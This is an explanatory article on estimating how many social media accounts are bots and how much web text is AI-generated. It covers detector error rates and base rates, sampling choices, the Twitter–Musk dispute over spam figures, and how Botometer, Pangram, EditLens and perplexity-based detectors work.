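# Social bot detection and the measurement of AI-generated text online: base rates, evasion and what carries over

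## Bots and AI-generated text as two measurement problems

A social bot is a social media account that software runs wholly or mostly. AI-generated text is text written by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have tried to estimate the share of social media accounts that are bots since about 2010, and others have tried to estimate the share of web text that comes from language models since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bots often do not identify themselves and AI-written pages seldom carry a label, so both groups of researchers rely on detectors, programs that score how likely an account is to be a bot or a text is to be AI-generated. Even a low error rate in a detector can change the estimated share greatly.

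### What the two terms cover

Researchers define "social bot" differently. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, include any account that software controls. Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2014), in *The Rise of Social Bots*, define it more narrowly as a program that also tries to pass for a person and perhaps to influence people. Under the broad definition, many bots are harmless and openly automated. Wojcik, Messing and colleagues (2018), in *Bots in the Twittersphere*, list an account that announces new titles on Netflix and another that posts random images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art.

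"Bot" also means something different from "fake" or "spam". In a 2022 article on the Inforrm blog, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, bot researchers at Indiana University, distinguish bots from fake accounts, which impersonate a person, and spam accounts, which mass-produce unsolicited promotion. A human may operate either of the latter two. A person and a program share control of a cyborg account, as when a blogger writes some posts and lets a plug-in send the rest.

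Text can also be a mix of human and AI work. If a person writes a draft and a language model revises it, the result is AI-edited. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counts a page if it contains either AI-generated or AI-edited text.

Bots and AI-generated text need separate counts, even on the same platform, because a bot can forward newspaper headlines written by people, and a person can paste a chatbot's answer into a post. The two overlap, and Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, already noted malicious accounts using the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 to write credible posts.

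### Why people want the figures

Much of the worry about bots concerns politics. Ferrara and colleagues recount that during the 2010 US midterm elections, bots supported some candidates and smeared others with thousands of tweets pointing to fake news. False stories are older than bots, but bots let one operator make a claim look as though many people endorse it. They can mislead markets in the same way. A bot campaign gave the impression of a lively discussion about a company called Cynk, automatic trading programs picked up the discussion, and the company's market value rose 200-fold, to $5 billion, before trading stopped.

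Advertisers and broadcasters also have a commercial interest in detecting bots, because they judge audiences by size and bots inflate the numbers. Cresci reports that 1,000 fake followers could cost as little as $12, and Ferrara and colleagues name television ratings among the measures that bots distort. Social scientists have a similar problem, since they treat posts as evidence of what people think and do. The chapter *Social Bots* (2023) includes a practical guide for researchers to finding bots in their data and possibly removing them.

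The usefulness of an overall bot share is debatable. Some studies that Cresci surveys find that bots played a pivotal role in spreading disinformation, while others find that they played no significant role. Yang and Menczer add that bots cluster by topic, with more in discussions of cryptocurrency than of cats, so whether the overall share is 5% or 20% makes little difference to an individual user.

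One concern about AI-generated text is how it changes what people read online. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults about these changes and then compared their beliefs with monthly samples of websites. Of those surveyed, 83% leaned towards agreeing that distinct writing styles are disappearing, but the samples showed no statistically significant evidence of this or of a decline in factual accuracy. In months with more AI text, pages tended to be more similar in meaning and more cheerful in tone. These are correlations across 33 months, and anything else that changed steadily over that period could also have produced them.

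The other concern is that developers train language models largely on text from the web, so the output of today's models becomes training material for the next ones. Researchers worry that this could cause model collapse, a decline in quality when models learn repeatedly from machine output. Dolezal and colleagues treat it as an open question whether this happens when the text comes from many different models rather than successive versions of one model. Either way, developers need to know how much of the web is machine-written to judge the size of the risk.

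### A short chronology

Cresci dates the first paper on detecting automated accounts in social networks to January 2010. Later that year, in *Who is Tweeting on Twitter*, Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2010) used a classifier to label 500,000 Twitter accounts as 48.7% human, 37.5% cyborg and 13.8% bot. In 2011 a team at Texas A&M University set up accounts that posted gibberish no human would want to read, and caught thousands of bots that followed them. Indiana University researchers opened a public detector in May 2014. It had served over a million requests by the time Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) described it in *BotOrNot*. It was later renamed Botometer, and academic studies often used it under that name.

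The 2016 US presidential election drew much wider public attention to social bots. In 2017 Varol and colleagues estimated that 9% to 15% of active English-language Twitter accounts were bots, while Twitter had given US regulators a figure of 5% to 8.5% in 2014. Doubts about the detection tools also grew. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tracked Botometer's scores for 4,134 accounts of known type over three months and found them imprecise, especially when applied to a different language. The bot share became a business dispute in 2022, when Elon Musk questioned Twitter's statement that fewer than 5% of its accounts were fake or spam after the company had accepted his offer to buy it.

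OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and web-scale estimates of AI-generated text arrived about three years later. The marketing firm Graphite examined 65,000 web addresses and found roughly equal numbers of new AI-generated and human-written articles, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Graphite has since replaced that study with one that averages three detectors instead of using one. The new figures are 3.3 points lower on average, according to a note on Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the AI share of new articles had stayed near 50% for more than a year.

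Other groups published lower figures in 2026. Dolezal and colleagues estimated that about 35% of websites newly published by mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted. In August, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported 10% of English-language pages, and in October Visokay and colleagues reported about 24% of pages in all languages. The estimates differ partly because the groups counted different things. For example, Graphite looked at new articles, whereas the Bestvater and Visokay figures include pages that people wrote long before ChatGPT.

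### One procedure in four steps

The Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, has estimated the prevalence of both bots and AI-generated text, in two studies eight years apart. Each step in one study corresponds to a step in the other.

Both studies took a sample, used a detector to score each item from 0 to 1, and flagged items that scored above a threshold. For the 2018 study, Wojcik and colleagues collected about 1.2 million tweets from the summer of 2017 that linked to popular websites, posted by roughly 140,000 accounts. They scored the accounts with Botometer, which combines more than a thousand features of an account's behaviour and connections, and set the threshold at 0.43. Suspected bots had posted 66% of the links. For the 2026 study, Bestvater and colleagues drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 snapshots of the web by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that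 archives public pages. They scored the pages with Open Pangram, a freely available model that uses only the text, and set the threshold at 0.2. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI authorship.

The threshold leaves the most room for judgement. It can be set so high that bots pass as people or so low that people get flagged as bots. In 2018 the researchers inspected a subset of the accounts themselves and chose the score that kept both kinds of error low, Stefan Wojcik explained in a Pew Research Center interview. In 2026 they chose the score that brought Open Pangram's results close to those of a commercial detector by the same developer, according to Pew's published methodology. Any errors the commercial detector makes therefore carry over to the 2026 threshold.

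An estimate of how common bots are also has to specify what is being counted. Pew's 66% is the share of links posted by suspected bots, which is consistent with an estimate that 9% to 15% of accounts are bots, because bots post so much. The 500 most active suspected bots posted 22% of the links to popular news sites, compared with 6% for the 500 most active humans.

Visokay and colleagues follow the same steps, then apply a statistical correction for the detectors' errors.

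### What a detector's errors do to a count

A hypothetical platform has 1,000 accounts, 100 of which are bots. A detector flags 80% of the bots and mistakenly flags 5% of the humans.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Humans | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The prevalence, or base rate, is the true share of bots (100 of 1,000, or 10%). Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of bots that the detector flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of humans that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Some papers instead give specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate, here 95%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots (80 of 125, or 64%). A researcher who does not know which accounts are bots sees only the bottom row, which gives a flagged share of 12.5%.

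All these terms apply equally to web pages, with AI-generated text in place of bots. The flagged share always has two parts, the machine items that the detector catches and the human items that it flags wrongly:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

On the invented platform that is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.125.

If only 20 of the 1,000 accounts are bots, the same detector flags 16 bots and 49 humans. The flagged share is 6.5%, more than three times the true 2%, and precision falls to about 25%. With no bots at all, the detector would still flag 50 accounts. With 500 bots, it flags 400 of them and 25 humans, so the flagged share is 42.5% when the true share is 50%. With 200 bots, the 40 missed bots and the 40 wrongly flagged humans cancel out, and the count is correct. The flagged share can therefore be too high when bots are rare and too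 low when they are common, even if the detector's error rates stay the same.

Even when errors cancel in a total, they still affect the people behind the 45 flagged accounts. After Pew published its 2018 study, several readers tested their own Twitter accounts and scored above the threshold. Wojcik replied that his team had set the threshold to get the overall share right, and that a study meant to judge individual accounts might have focused on avoiding false positives. Visokay and colleagues describe how the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review in October 2026 after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI. An estimate of how much text is AI-generated cannot show whether a particular story was written with AI.

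### The base rate and the arms race

The base-rate problem is most serious where the items being detected are rare, as bots may be among accounts. If a quarter of web pages now contain AI text, false positives should matter less to the overall estimate, and missed pages more. But the problem can still arise in parts of the web where AI text is much rarer. On .edu sites, Bestvater and colleagues' detector flagged 1.03% of pages in 2026. It had flagged 0.57% in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when nearly every flag must have been a mistake. If that error rate held, about half of the pages flagged in 2026 would be mistakes, though each percentage is based on fewer than 20 flagged pages.

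The arms race between bot developers and detectors may only partly carry over to AI-generated text. Varol and colleagues expected deception and detection to keep driving each other indefinitely, and Cresci's history supports this. Bot developers answered each generation of detectors with more convincing accounts, until users in one experiment could recognise 91% of older bots but only 24% of newer ones. These developers had a strong reason to adapt, since platforms remove the bots they find. A roofing contractor who fills a website with AI text, by contrast, may not care whether a detector flags it. But language models change with every release, so a detector trained on the output of older models may miss more of the new text even if nobody tries to evade it.

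## Deciding what to count and drawing the sample

Before running a detector, researchers must decide which items count as machine-made (the category), whether to count accounts, posts, pages or words (the unit), what total to divide by (the denominator) and which list to sample from (the sampling frame). Two teams that choose differently can correctly report very different shares for the same platform.

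### Which accounts count

The usual labels for accounts overlap. A program that poses as a nurse and posts advertisements for diet pills is a bot, a fake account and a spammer. A hired worker who does the same by hand is a fake and a spammer but not a bot. A program that openly posts earthquake alerts is only a bot. In their Inforrm article, Yang and Menczer used "inauthentic accounts" for fakes, spammers and malicious bots together, and thought that Twitter was counting the same thing. That category excludes harmless bots and includes some accounts run by people, so the count can be higher or lower than a count of bots.

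Part-automated accounts are harder to classify. Some people sell or rent out their accounts, and others "donate" their login details to an organisation that posts on their behalf. The same account may carry its owner's remarks about football and a campaign's scheduled messages. Yang and Menczer conclude that any line between authentic and inauthentic accounts will produce mistakes. The 2010 Twitter study avoided this two-way split by sorting accounts into humans, bots and cyborgs. Counting cyborgs as bots would have raised its bot share from 13.8% to 51.3%.

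### Which text counts

Like a cyborg account, a text can be part human and part machine. Someone might rewrite half of a language model's draft, or write every sentence and have a model fix the grammar. The finished text seldom shows who contributed what, so Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, recruited 99 people to write essays and scientific texts in an editor that logged every change. The participants wrote first without help and then with one of five language models, which could continue the text or revise a passage on request. The researchers used the logs to label each token (a word or part of a word) as human, AI or mixed. They excluded texts in which someone had pasted more than 60 characters from elsewhere, since the pasted passage might have come from another chatbot.

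The resulting dataset, AITDNA, has 362 texts. On average, a model produced about half of the tokens, and authorship switched between person and model 23 times in a text of some 460 words. To give such a text a single label, a researcher has to choose the share of AI tokens above which it counts as AI-generated. Dycke and colleagues consider many cut-offs plausible, typically between 10% and 50%. They tested one detector on the same texts and changed only the cut-off within that range. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and runs from 0 to 1, varied by 0.07 on AITDNA and by as much as 0.8 on another collection. They also found two older collections in which every AI-revised document was labelled "AI", even though some contained no AI tokens.

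Many people care more about what the model did than about how many tokens it generated. A university might let students use a model to polish their language but not to supply the argument. When Dycke and colleagues counted only AI sentences that came from requests other than polishing, the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram scored about 0.25, though they had scored above 0.9 at finding documents that were mostly AI-written. Detectors work from the text without the request that produced it, so a web-wide estimate can measure AI involvement but can hardly measure improper use.

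Visokay and colleagues ran AITDNA through the two detectors they used for their web estimate. Open Pangram is trained on labelled examples, whereas Binoculars scores how predictable a text is to language models. Both flagged more documents as the share of AI tokens rose, but Open Pangram flagged 94% of all the co-written texts and Binoculars 34%. Open Pangram flagged at least a quarter of the documents that were less than one-quarter AI-written, while Binoculars flagged fewer than half of those that were more than three-quarters AI-written. On a separate collection of fully AI-generated English text, the two detectors flagged similar shares, 72% and 73%.

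These rates imply that the two detectors would give very different estimates wherever mixed text is common. Suppose that 10% of pages are fully AI-generated, 20% are co-written and the rest are human-written. Ignoring false positives, Open Pangram would flag 26% of pages and Binoculars 14%. The choice of detector therefore partly determines how much mixed text a study counts, though detection rates on real web pages may differ from those on AITDNA's essays.

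More AI editing does not always make a text easier to detect. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (2026) describes OpAI-Bench, a test collection built by revising human-written documents with AI in stages, with nine versions of each. Detectors often did worse on the intermediate versions than on either the human originals or the heavily edited ones.

The web studies differ in how they handle mixed text. Dolezal et al. report fully AI-generated websites separately and also give a total that includes AI-assisted ones. Bestvater et al. and Visokay et al. give only a combined figure. For non-English pages, Visokay et al. had no labelled examples of AI-edited text, so their detector could give only a yes-or-no answer.

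### Bots with human text, people with AI text

On a social platform, a researcher can classify the account, the text or both. Here is an invented set of 1,000 posts:

| | Text from a language model | Other text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account run by software | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Account run by a person | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Bots made 20% of these posts and language models wrote 15%. Only 50 posts involve both, so a perfect text detector would miss 150 of the 200 bot posts, and a perfect bot classifier would miss 100 of the 150 AI-written ones. Because of this overlap, 30% of the posts involve a bot or a language model, not the 35% that comes from adding the two shares. The "other text" includes earthquake alerts that a program fills in from a template, so people did not write all of it.

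### Units and denominators

A study's headline figure doesn't always make clear what was counted. Dolezal and colleagues report a share of websites, but their detector read only the longest paragraph of each page. According to Visokay and colleagues, the sample contained one address per host, so each site counted once however many pages it had. Visokay and colleagues counted pages instead. In their August 2026 data, the 99% of domains with the fewest important links pointing to them held only 70.5% of the pages. AI text is most common on those domains, so counting each domain once would tend to give a higher share than counting pages.

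The denominator can change the answer even more. In a hypothetical web of 1,000 pages, 100 contain AI text. Publishers added 100 of the pages this year, and 30 of those contain AI text. Readers make 100,000 visits a month, 5,000 of them to pages with AI text. The AI share is therefore 10% of all pages, 30% of new pages and 5% of visits.

| Denominator | With AI text | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
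| All pages | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Pages published this year | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Visits in a month | 5,000 | 100,000 | 5% |

All the rows describe the same web and use the same detector. The 30% measures what people are publishing now, the 10% what has accumulated, and the 5% what readers come across. The 5% follows if an average page with AI text gets about half as many visits as an average page without it.

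Bestvater and colleagues' July 2026 sample shows the first two effects in real data. Their detector flagged 10% of all English-language pages, but 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages in each snapshot carry a date, and those pages are not a random subset, so the 35% may not hold for new pages in general.

The share among all pages can also keep rising after the share among new pages has levelled off. If the invented web gains another 100 pages next year, and 30 of them again contain AI text, the share of new pages stays at 30% while the share of all pages rises from 10% to 11.8%. The share among new pages also depends on how pages are dated. Dolezal and colleagues use a page's earliest copy in the Internet Archive, so an old page that the Archive discovered late counts as new.

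Counting words instead of pages would give more weight to long pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30% of pages with 300 words or more contain AI text, compared with 15% of pages under 150 words. The AI share of words could therefore be higher than the AI share of pages, which matters to developers who train models on the text. But not every word on a mixed page comes from a model. Their method also assumes that detectors catch AI text equally well at every length, but detectors are weakest on short text, so part of the gap may come from short AI pages that they missed.

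To approximate what readers see, Visokay and colleagues propose weighting pages by PageRank, which estimates how often someone following links at random would visit a site. The most central tier of sites holds 4% of the pages in their data but 30% of the PageRank, while the least central holds 38% of the pages and 21% of the PageRank. AI text appears on 11.6% of pages in the most central tier and 27.5% in the least central, so weighting by PageRank would lower the overall share below their page-based estimate of 24%. PageRank only roughly reflects readership because many people reach pages through search engines and apps rather than by following links.

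### The dispute over Twitter's 5%

Twitter's annual report for 2021 estimated that false or spam accounts made up "fewer than 5% of our mDAU" in the fourth quarter. These monetizable daily active users are accounts that log in on a given day through Twitter's website, a paid product or an app that can show advertisements. Twitter averaged 217 million of them that quarter, so the estimate implied fewer than about 10.9 million false or spam accounts. The company warned that it had used "significant judgment" and that the true number could be higher.

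Twitter explained its method in a court reply to Musk, reprinted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Twitter v. Musk* (2022). Human reviewers, not a detector, judged a random sample of 100 accounts a day, or about 9,000 a quarter. More than one person reviewed each account, and they could see private data as well as public posts. Yang and Menczer point out that outside researchers lack private data such as phone numbers and IP addresses. Twitter was also removing more than a million spam accounts a day, typically during or soon after sign-up, and locking millions a week that failed tests such as CAPTCHAs. Techdirt's *If Someone Is Prattling On About Spam On Twitter* (2022) stresses that the 5% covered only what was left after these removals, not how much spam people were trying to put on the platform.

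Musk agreed in April 2022 to buy Twitter for about $44 billion, and in July he said he was terminating the agreement. Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase. He and his two holding companies responded with *Defendants’ Verified Counterclaims, Answer, and Affirmative Defenses to Plaintiff’s Verified Complaint* (2022), objecting that 100 accounts a day was a tiny fraction of Twitter's users, that reviewers relied on gut judgement, and that the under-5% figure had not changed since Twitter began reporting mDAU in its 2018 annual report.

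The objection to the sample size is weak. The precision of a random sample depends on how many items it contains, and hardly at all on the fraction of a large population that they represent. For a share *p* and a sample of *n*, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 9,000 accounts, the margin of error is about one percentage point if half of the accounts are spam, which matches Techdirt's figure. If 5% are spam, the margin is less than half a point.

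The reviewers' accuracy is a more serious problem, because a larger sample does not correct their mistakes. If they recognised only two-thirds of the spam accounts, a measured rate of 4% would mean a true rate of 6%. The Musk Parties alleged that Twitter's reviewers had judged some accounts real that the company later found to be false or spam. They also said that Twitter would not explain how it trained the reviewers or checked their results. Twitter replied that it had explained its criteria.

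Musk's side made its own estimate from the Firehose, Twitter's stream of public tweets and likes. Its analysts ran a publicly available detector on the accounts that appeared there in early July 2022 and concluded that a third of them might be false or spam. They estimated that these accounts made up about 30% of mDAU. False or spam accounts would then be about 10% of mDAU even if every account that didn't tweet or like was genuine, so the analysts argued that the true share was at least twice Twitter's figure.

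The calculation is valid only if all the visible accounts belong to mDAU. Twitter replied that many did not. For instance, its definition excludes accounts that log in only through software that cannot show advertisements. If enough of the flagged accounts were outside mDAU, the 10% minimum would no longer hold. Twitter also objected to the detector, Botometer, which looks for automation rather than for false or spam accounts as Twitter defined them. Earlier that year, Botometer had rated Musk's account as highly likely to be a bot.

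Several other figures circulated during or before the dispute, and each had a different numerator or denominator:

| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | False or spam accounts, as judged by Twitter's reviewers | mDAU |
| About 33% | Possible false or spam accounts, according to Botometer | Accounts visible in the Firehose |
| At least 10% | The same flagged accounts | mDAU, if all visible accounts belong to it |
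| 70.2% | Fake accounts, according to the marketing firm SparkToro's tool | Musk's own followers |
| 9% to 15% | Bots, in the 2017 study by Varol and colleagues | Active English-language accounts |

News reports sometimes mixed up the figures. Chase reported that Musk argued up to 30% of mDAU could be spam or bots, but the counterclaims apply the one-third figure only to visible accounts. Social Media Today wrote that Musk's team put fake and spam accounts at 27% of mDAU. The counterclaims contain a similar figure, but it is for users who Musk said did not see advertisements (65 million of the 238 million mDAU in the second quarter of 2022).

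In August 2022, the judge in *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al*, Kathaleen McCormick (2022), called a request that would have covered trillions of data points "absurdly broad" and rejected it. She ordered Twitter to hand over the 9,000 accounts it had reviewed for the fourth quarter of 2021, along with documents showing how it had selected them. Musk's experts could then have judged the same accounts, which would have tested Twitter's estimate much better than running Botometer on a different population. Musk completed the purchase that October, before any trial, so no court ruled on whether the 5% figure was accurate.

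Twitter had the better sample for its own question, because it drew at random from the population it reported on and could use private data. But outsiders could not check its reviewers' error rate.

### Where the sample comes from

The Firehose is a good frame for studying public activity on Twitter but a poor one for studying users, since about 70% of mDAU neither tweet nor like anything publicly on a given day. Samples of tweets also favour busy accounts. Twitter sold access to the Decahose, a random 10% of the Firehose. An account that tweets once has a 10% chance of appearing in it, while one that tweets 50 times has a 99.5% chance. If bots tweet more than people, they will be overrepresented among the sampled accounts unless the researcher corrects for activity.

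Keyword samples add a further bias. Bots cluster by topic, so a bot share measured on one topic does not apply to Twitter as a whole. The 2018 Pew study had a similar restriction because it covered only tweets that linked to popular websites.

Old tweets create the opposite problem. The Musk Parties found that Twitter's historical data left out tweets from accounts the company had since suspended. Anyone who samples such an archive will miss much of the spam that Twitter later caught, and so will underestimate how common spam was at the time.

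No company has a complete list of web pages the way Twitter has a list of its accounts. Common Crawl comes close enough for many purposes, because it publishes an index of every page in each snapshot and researchers can sample from it at random. Bestvater and colleagues drew pages purely at random. Visokay and colleagues sampled well-connected sites more heavily, because a simple random sample would contain few of them, and then weighted the results to match the full snapshot. They also included pages in other languages, which lowers the overall share with AI text. They estimate that 33% of English-only pages contain AI text, compared with 17% of pages with no English.

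Common Crawl's crawler cannot reach pages behind logins, content inside apps or sites that block it. Paywalled sites are probably underrepresented, and many of the major social platforms are missing even where their posts are public. The effect on the measured AI share is hard to predict. Common Crawl will overstate the AI share of the web if the sites that block crawlers are mainly newspapers with human writers, and understate it if AI text is more common in closed apps than on open pages. These gaps matter less to someone studying training data, because developers build much of it from Common Crawl.

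Researchers then also remove short pages, because detectors need enough text to work with. Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. These pages made up 58% of the captures in Common Crawl's snapshots from 2019 to 2026. This threshold excludes most individual posts, comments and reviews. When a site collects many comments on one long page, the detector scores them as a single document. The estimates therefore cannot be applied to social media, where most bot research took place.

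Dolezal and colleagues used the Internet Archive, whose index records when it first saved each page. This makes it better suited to measuring new material, but the Archive has saved more pages over time and over-represents popular sites. To offset this, they balanced their sample by date, file type, domain ending and how deep each page sat within its site. They kept only English text and dropped any page whose longest paragraph had fewer than 100 words, which would have excluded captioned photo galleries and pages of short product listings.

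Sampling frames also change over time. Common Crawl has changed its crawling policy to combat link spam. Between 2019 and 2026, the proportion of eligible pages with at least 300 words rose from 49% to 54%. Since AI text is easier to detect on long pages, this shift could raise the share of pages flagged as AI-generated even if the true share stayed the same.

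## How bot classifiers and AI-text detectors work

Most bot classifiers learn from accounts that someone has labelled as bot or human. Some text detectors learn from labelled texts in the same way, while others measure how predictable the wording is to a language model. Bot classifiers can also use an account's history and contacts, whereas text detectors often have only the words on a page.

### Botometer

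Botometer collects an account's profile, its recent tweets and other people's tweets that mention it. It converts these into features, which are numbers such as the account's age or the average time between its tweets. The third version used 1,209 features (Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, 2020, *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*). These features cover the account's profile, the accounts connected to it, its network of retweets and mentions, and the timing, content and sentiment of its posts.

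A random forest then turns the features into a score. It consists of many decision trees, typically 100, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests. One tree might check whether the account follows far more accounts than follow it, and then whether it posts at regular intervals. Each tree is trained on a different random selection of the labelled accounts, so the trees apply different tests. If 70 of 100 trees classify the account as a bot, the raw score is 0.70. The score depends on which labelled accounts the forest was trained on, so 0.70 does not mean that the account has a 70% chance of being a bot.

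Classifiers often give low bot scores to bots unlike those in their training data. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues trained random forests on one collection of accounts and tested them on another. Human accounts still scored low, but so did many of the unfamiliar bots. The features that expose one kind of bot may be useless for another. Fake followers, for example, stand out because they follow many accounts and few follow them back, while sentiment is a better clue for bots that attack or support political candidates.

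The fourth version, released in 2020, therefore added a specialised forest for each of several classes of bot, including spammers, fake followers, political bots and bots that declare themselves. Each specialised forest learns from one class of bots and an equal number of humans. The older, general forest remains, mainly to recognise humans. If it gives an account a bot score of *s*, it casts a vote of 1 − *s* for "human". The account's score comes from the forest with the strongest vote.

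Suppose the general forest gives an account a bot score of 0.30, which counts as a vote of 0.70 for "human". The fake-follower forest gives it 0.85, and the other specialised forests give less. Because 0.85 is higher than 0.70, the account scores 0.85 before a final calibration. If the highest specialised score had been 0.60, the general forest's vote would have been the strongest, and the score would have been 0.30.

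The new design raised average recall on six test collections from 42% to 84%, though two of the six shared some bots with the training data. *Social Bots* explains that the fourth version also reports the specialised forests' scores, so researchers can look separately at spammers or fake followers. The strongest-vote rule pushes the scores of likely bots towards one and those of likely humans towards zero. A threshold chosen for an earlier version, such as the 0.43 in Pew's 2018 study, would therefore flag a different set of accounts in the fourth.

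Later versions of Botometer also report a "complete automation probability", the estimated chance that an account with a given score or higher is fully automated. This is the precision a researcher would get by using that score as the threshold, so it is lower where bots are rarer. It can help someone judge a single account, but it is a poor way to estimate how common bots are, because its calculation already assumes a figure for that.

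### Classifiers that use posts or networks

Some bot classifiers rely mainly on what accounts post. They use a language model to represent each post as a list of numbers, then learn which patterns are common among labelled bots. This approach works even when a platform hides follower lists. It may miss a bot that forwards newspaper headlines, because people wrote the headlines. Unlike an AI-text detector, it can flag an account for repeatedly posting the same advertisement, even if a person wrote it.

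Other classifiers use the network of followers. A graph neural network combines each account's features with a summary of its neighbours' features, then repeats the step so that neighbours' neighbours also count. An account with an ordinary profile can get a high bot score because most of its followers look like bots. For the same reason, the method may wrongly flag a person whom many bots follow and miss a bot with mostly human followers. Detectors can also combine text and network evidence. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) cites one from 2024 that uses the language model BERT with the graph method GraphSAGE. These classifiers score accounts individually, whereas some other methods look for groups of accounts that act together.

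### Pangram and EditLens

Pangram, a commercial detector from Pangram Labs, is a neural network that learns useful patterns directly from labelled texts, whereas Botometer's developers chose its features by hand. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes an initial training pool of about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, more than half of them reviews.

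The AI examples in the training set have to resemble the human ones. If most of the human texts were reviews and most of the AI texts were essays, the network could score well by learning to tell reviews from essays. Emi and Spero therefore generated a "synthetic mirror" of each human document. For a review, they asked a language model to review the same business with the same star rating and at about the same length. For an essay, they had the model suggest a title for the original and then write a new essay with that title. They sometimes gave the model the original's opening sentences to continue, which made the styles more alike. They also removed phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay" so that the network could not rely on them.

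Accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 random training examples per type of text, probably because most texts were easy to classify. Emi and Spero then ran the trained network over the human pool to find documents it wrongly flagged as AI. They added a sample of these documents to the training set, along with a synthetic mirror of each, and trained the network again. They repeated this cycle until the network stopped improving. The false-positive rate on human documents they had set aside fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

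This procedure teaches the network about difficult human texts only if the pool contains them, and many web pages are unlike a review or a book. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) warns that false positives are more likely on bullet-point lists, technical manuals, reference sections and templated writing. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives from Open Pangram, the free model used for their estimate and Pew's, clustered on particular sites. They suspect that the sites' templates triggered the flags.

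The 2024 detector sorted texts into human and AI. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, extended the method to AI-edited text. They collected 303 editing requests, such as "Make this more formal", and had language models apply them to human texts from before ChatGPT. They then measured how far each edited text had moved from its original. One of their measures compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. If the distance *d* is 0.03 or less, the text gets a training label of 0, and if it is 0.15 or more, the label is 1. In between, the label is

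(*d* − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

A text at a distance of 0.09 therefore gets a label of 0.5. The network learns to predict this label from the edited text alone, so it can score a web page without the original draft, which researchers almost never have.

Scoring the whole text avoids a problem with labelling each word as human or AI, as the AITDNA dataset does. If a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, the words may be the model's while the ideas are still the person's. Thai and colleagues argue that word-by-word labels cannot properly describe such a text. When they tested their detector on edits by the writing assistant Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. To check the distances they used as labels, they asked three experienced readers which of two edited texts contained more AI editing, and the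 readers' choices agreed moderately well with the distances.

But distance from the original measures how much a text changed, which may differ from how much the change matters. Correcting one number in a medical article could reverse its advice but barely alter the distance. Thai and colleagues used a second measure, based on overlapping phrases, that ignores deletions, so it records no change if a model only cuts a text in half.

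AI-text detectors rely partly on vocabulary. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" was 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times. In *Seeing in Pangram Space*, Pangram staff tested what each layer of their network could distinguish. A simple classifier using only the second layer's output was right 83% of the time, and one using layer 24 made no mistakes, although the test had only 100 texts. The second layer's accuracy suggests that much of the difference lies in word choice and that later layers add less obvious patterns.

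Pangram Labs has released two small models based on EditLens for non-commercial use and says they can run on a MacBook. Researchers call one of them Open Pangram, which is adapted from Meta's language model Llama-3.2-3B. The commercial Pangram 3.3 scores text from 0 to 1. It classes text scoring up to 0.25 as human, text scoring 0.75 or more as AI, and text in between as one of two levels of AI assistance. Users can therefore set a high threshold to count only fully AI-generated text, or a lower one to include AI-assisted text.

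Machine-translated text is harder to classify as human-written or AI-generated. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the model card for Pangram 4.1, a later commercial version, lists AI translations as out of scope. If a company writes its product pages in German and has a language model translate them into English, the English pages are AI-generated in one sense, but a detector may or may not flag them. An estimate of AI text on the web may therefore count some translations and miss others.

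### Perplexity and Binoculars

A perplexity detector measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and it needs no labelled AI texts for training. Language models generate text by assigning a probability to each possible next token and usually selecting a likely one. Human writing tends to be less predictable, so very predictable text is a sign of machine authorship.

For a text of *L* tokens, log-perplexity is the average surprise at the tokens that actually appear:

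log-perplexity = −(1/*L*) × Σ log *P*(actual token)

*P* is the probability that a scoring model gives the token based on all the text before it. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the log-perplexity is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, as though each token were one of two equally likely options.

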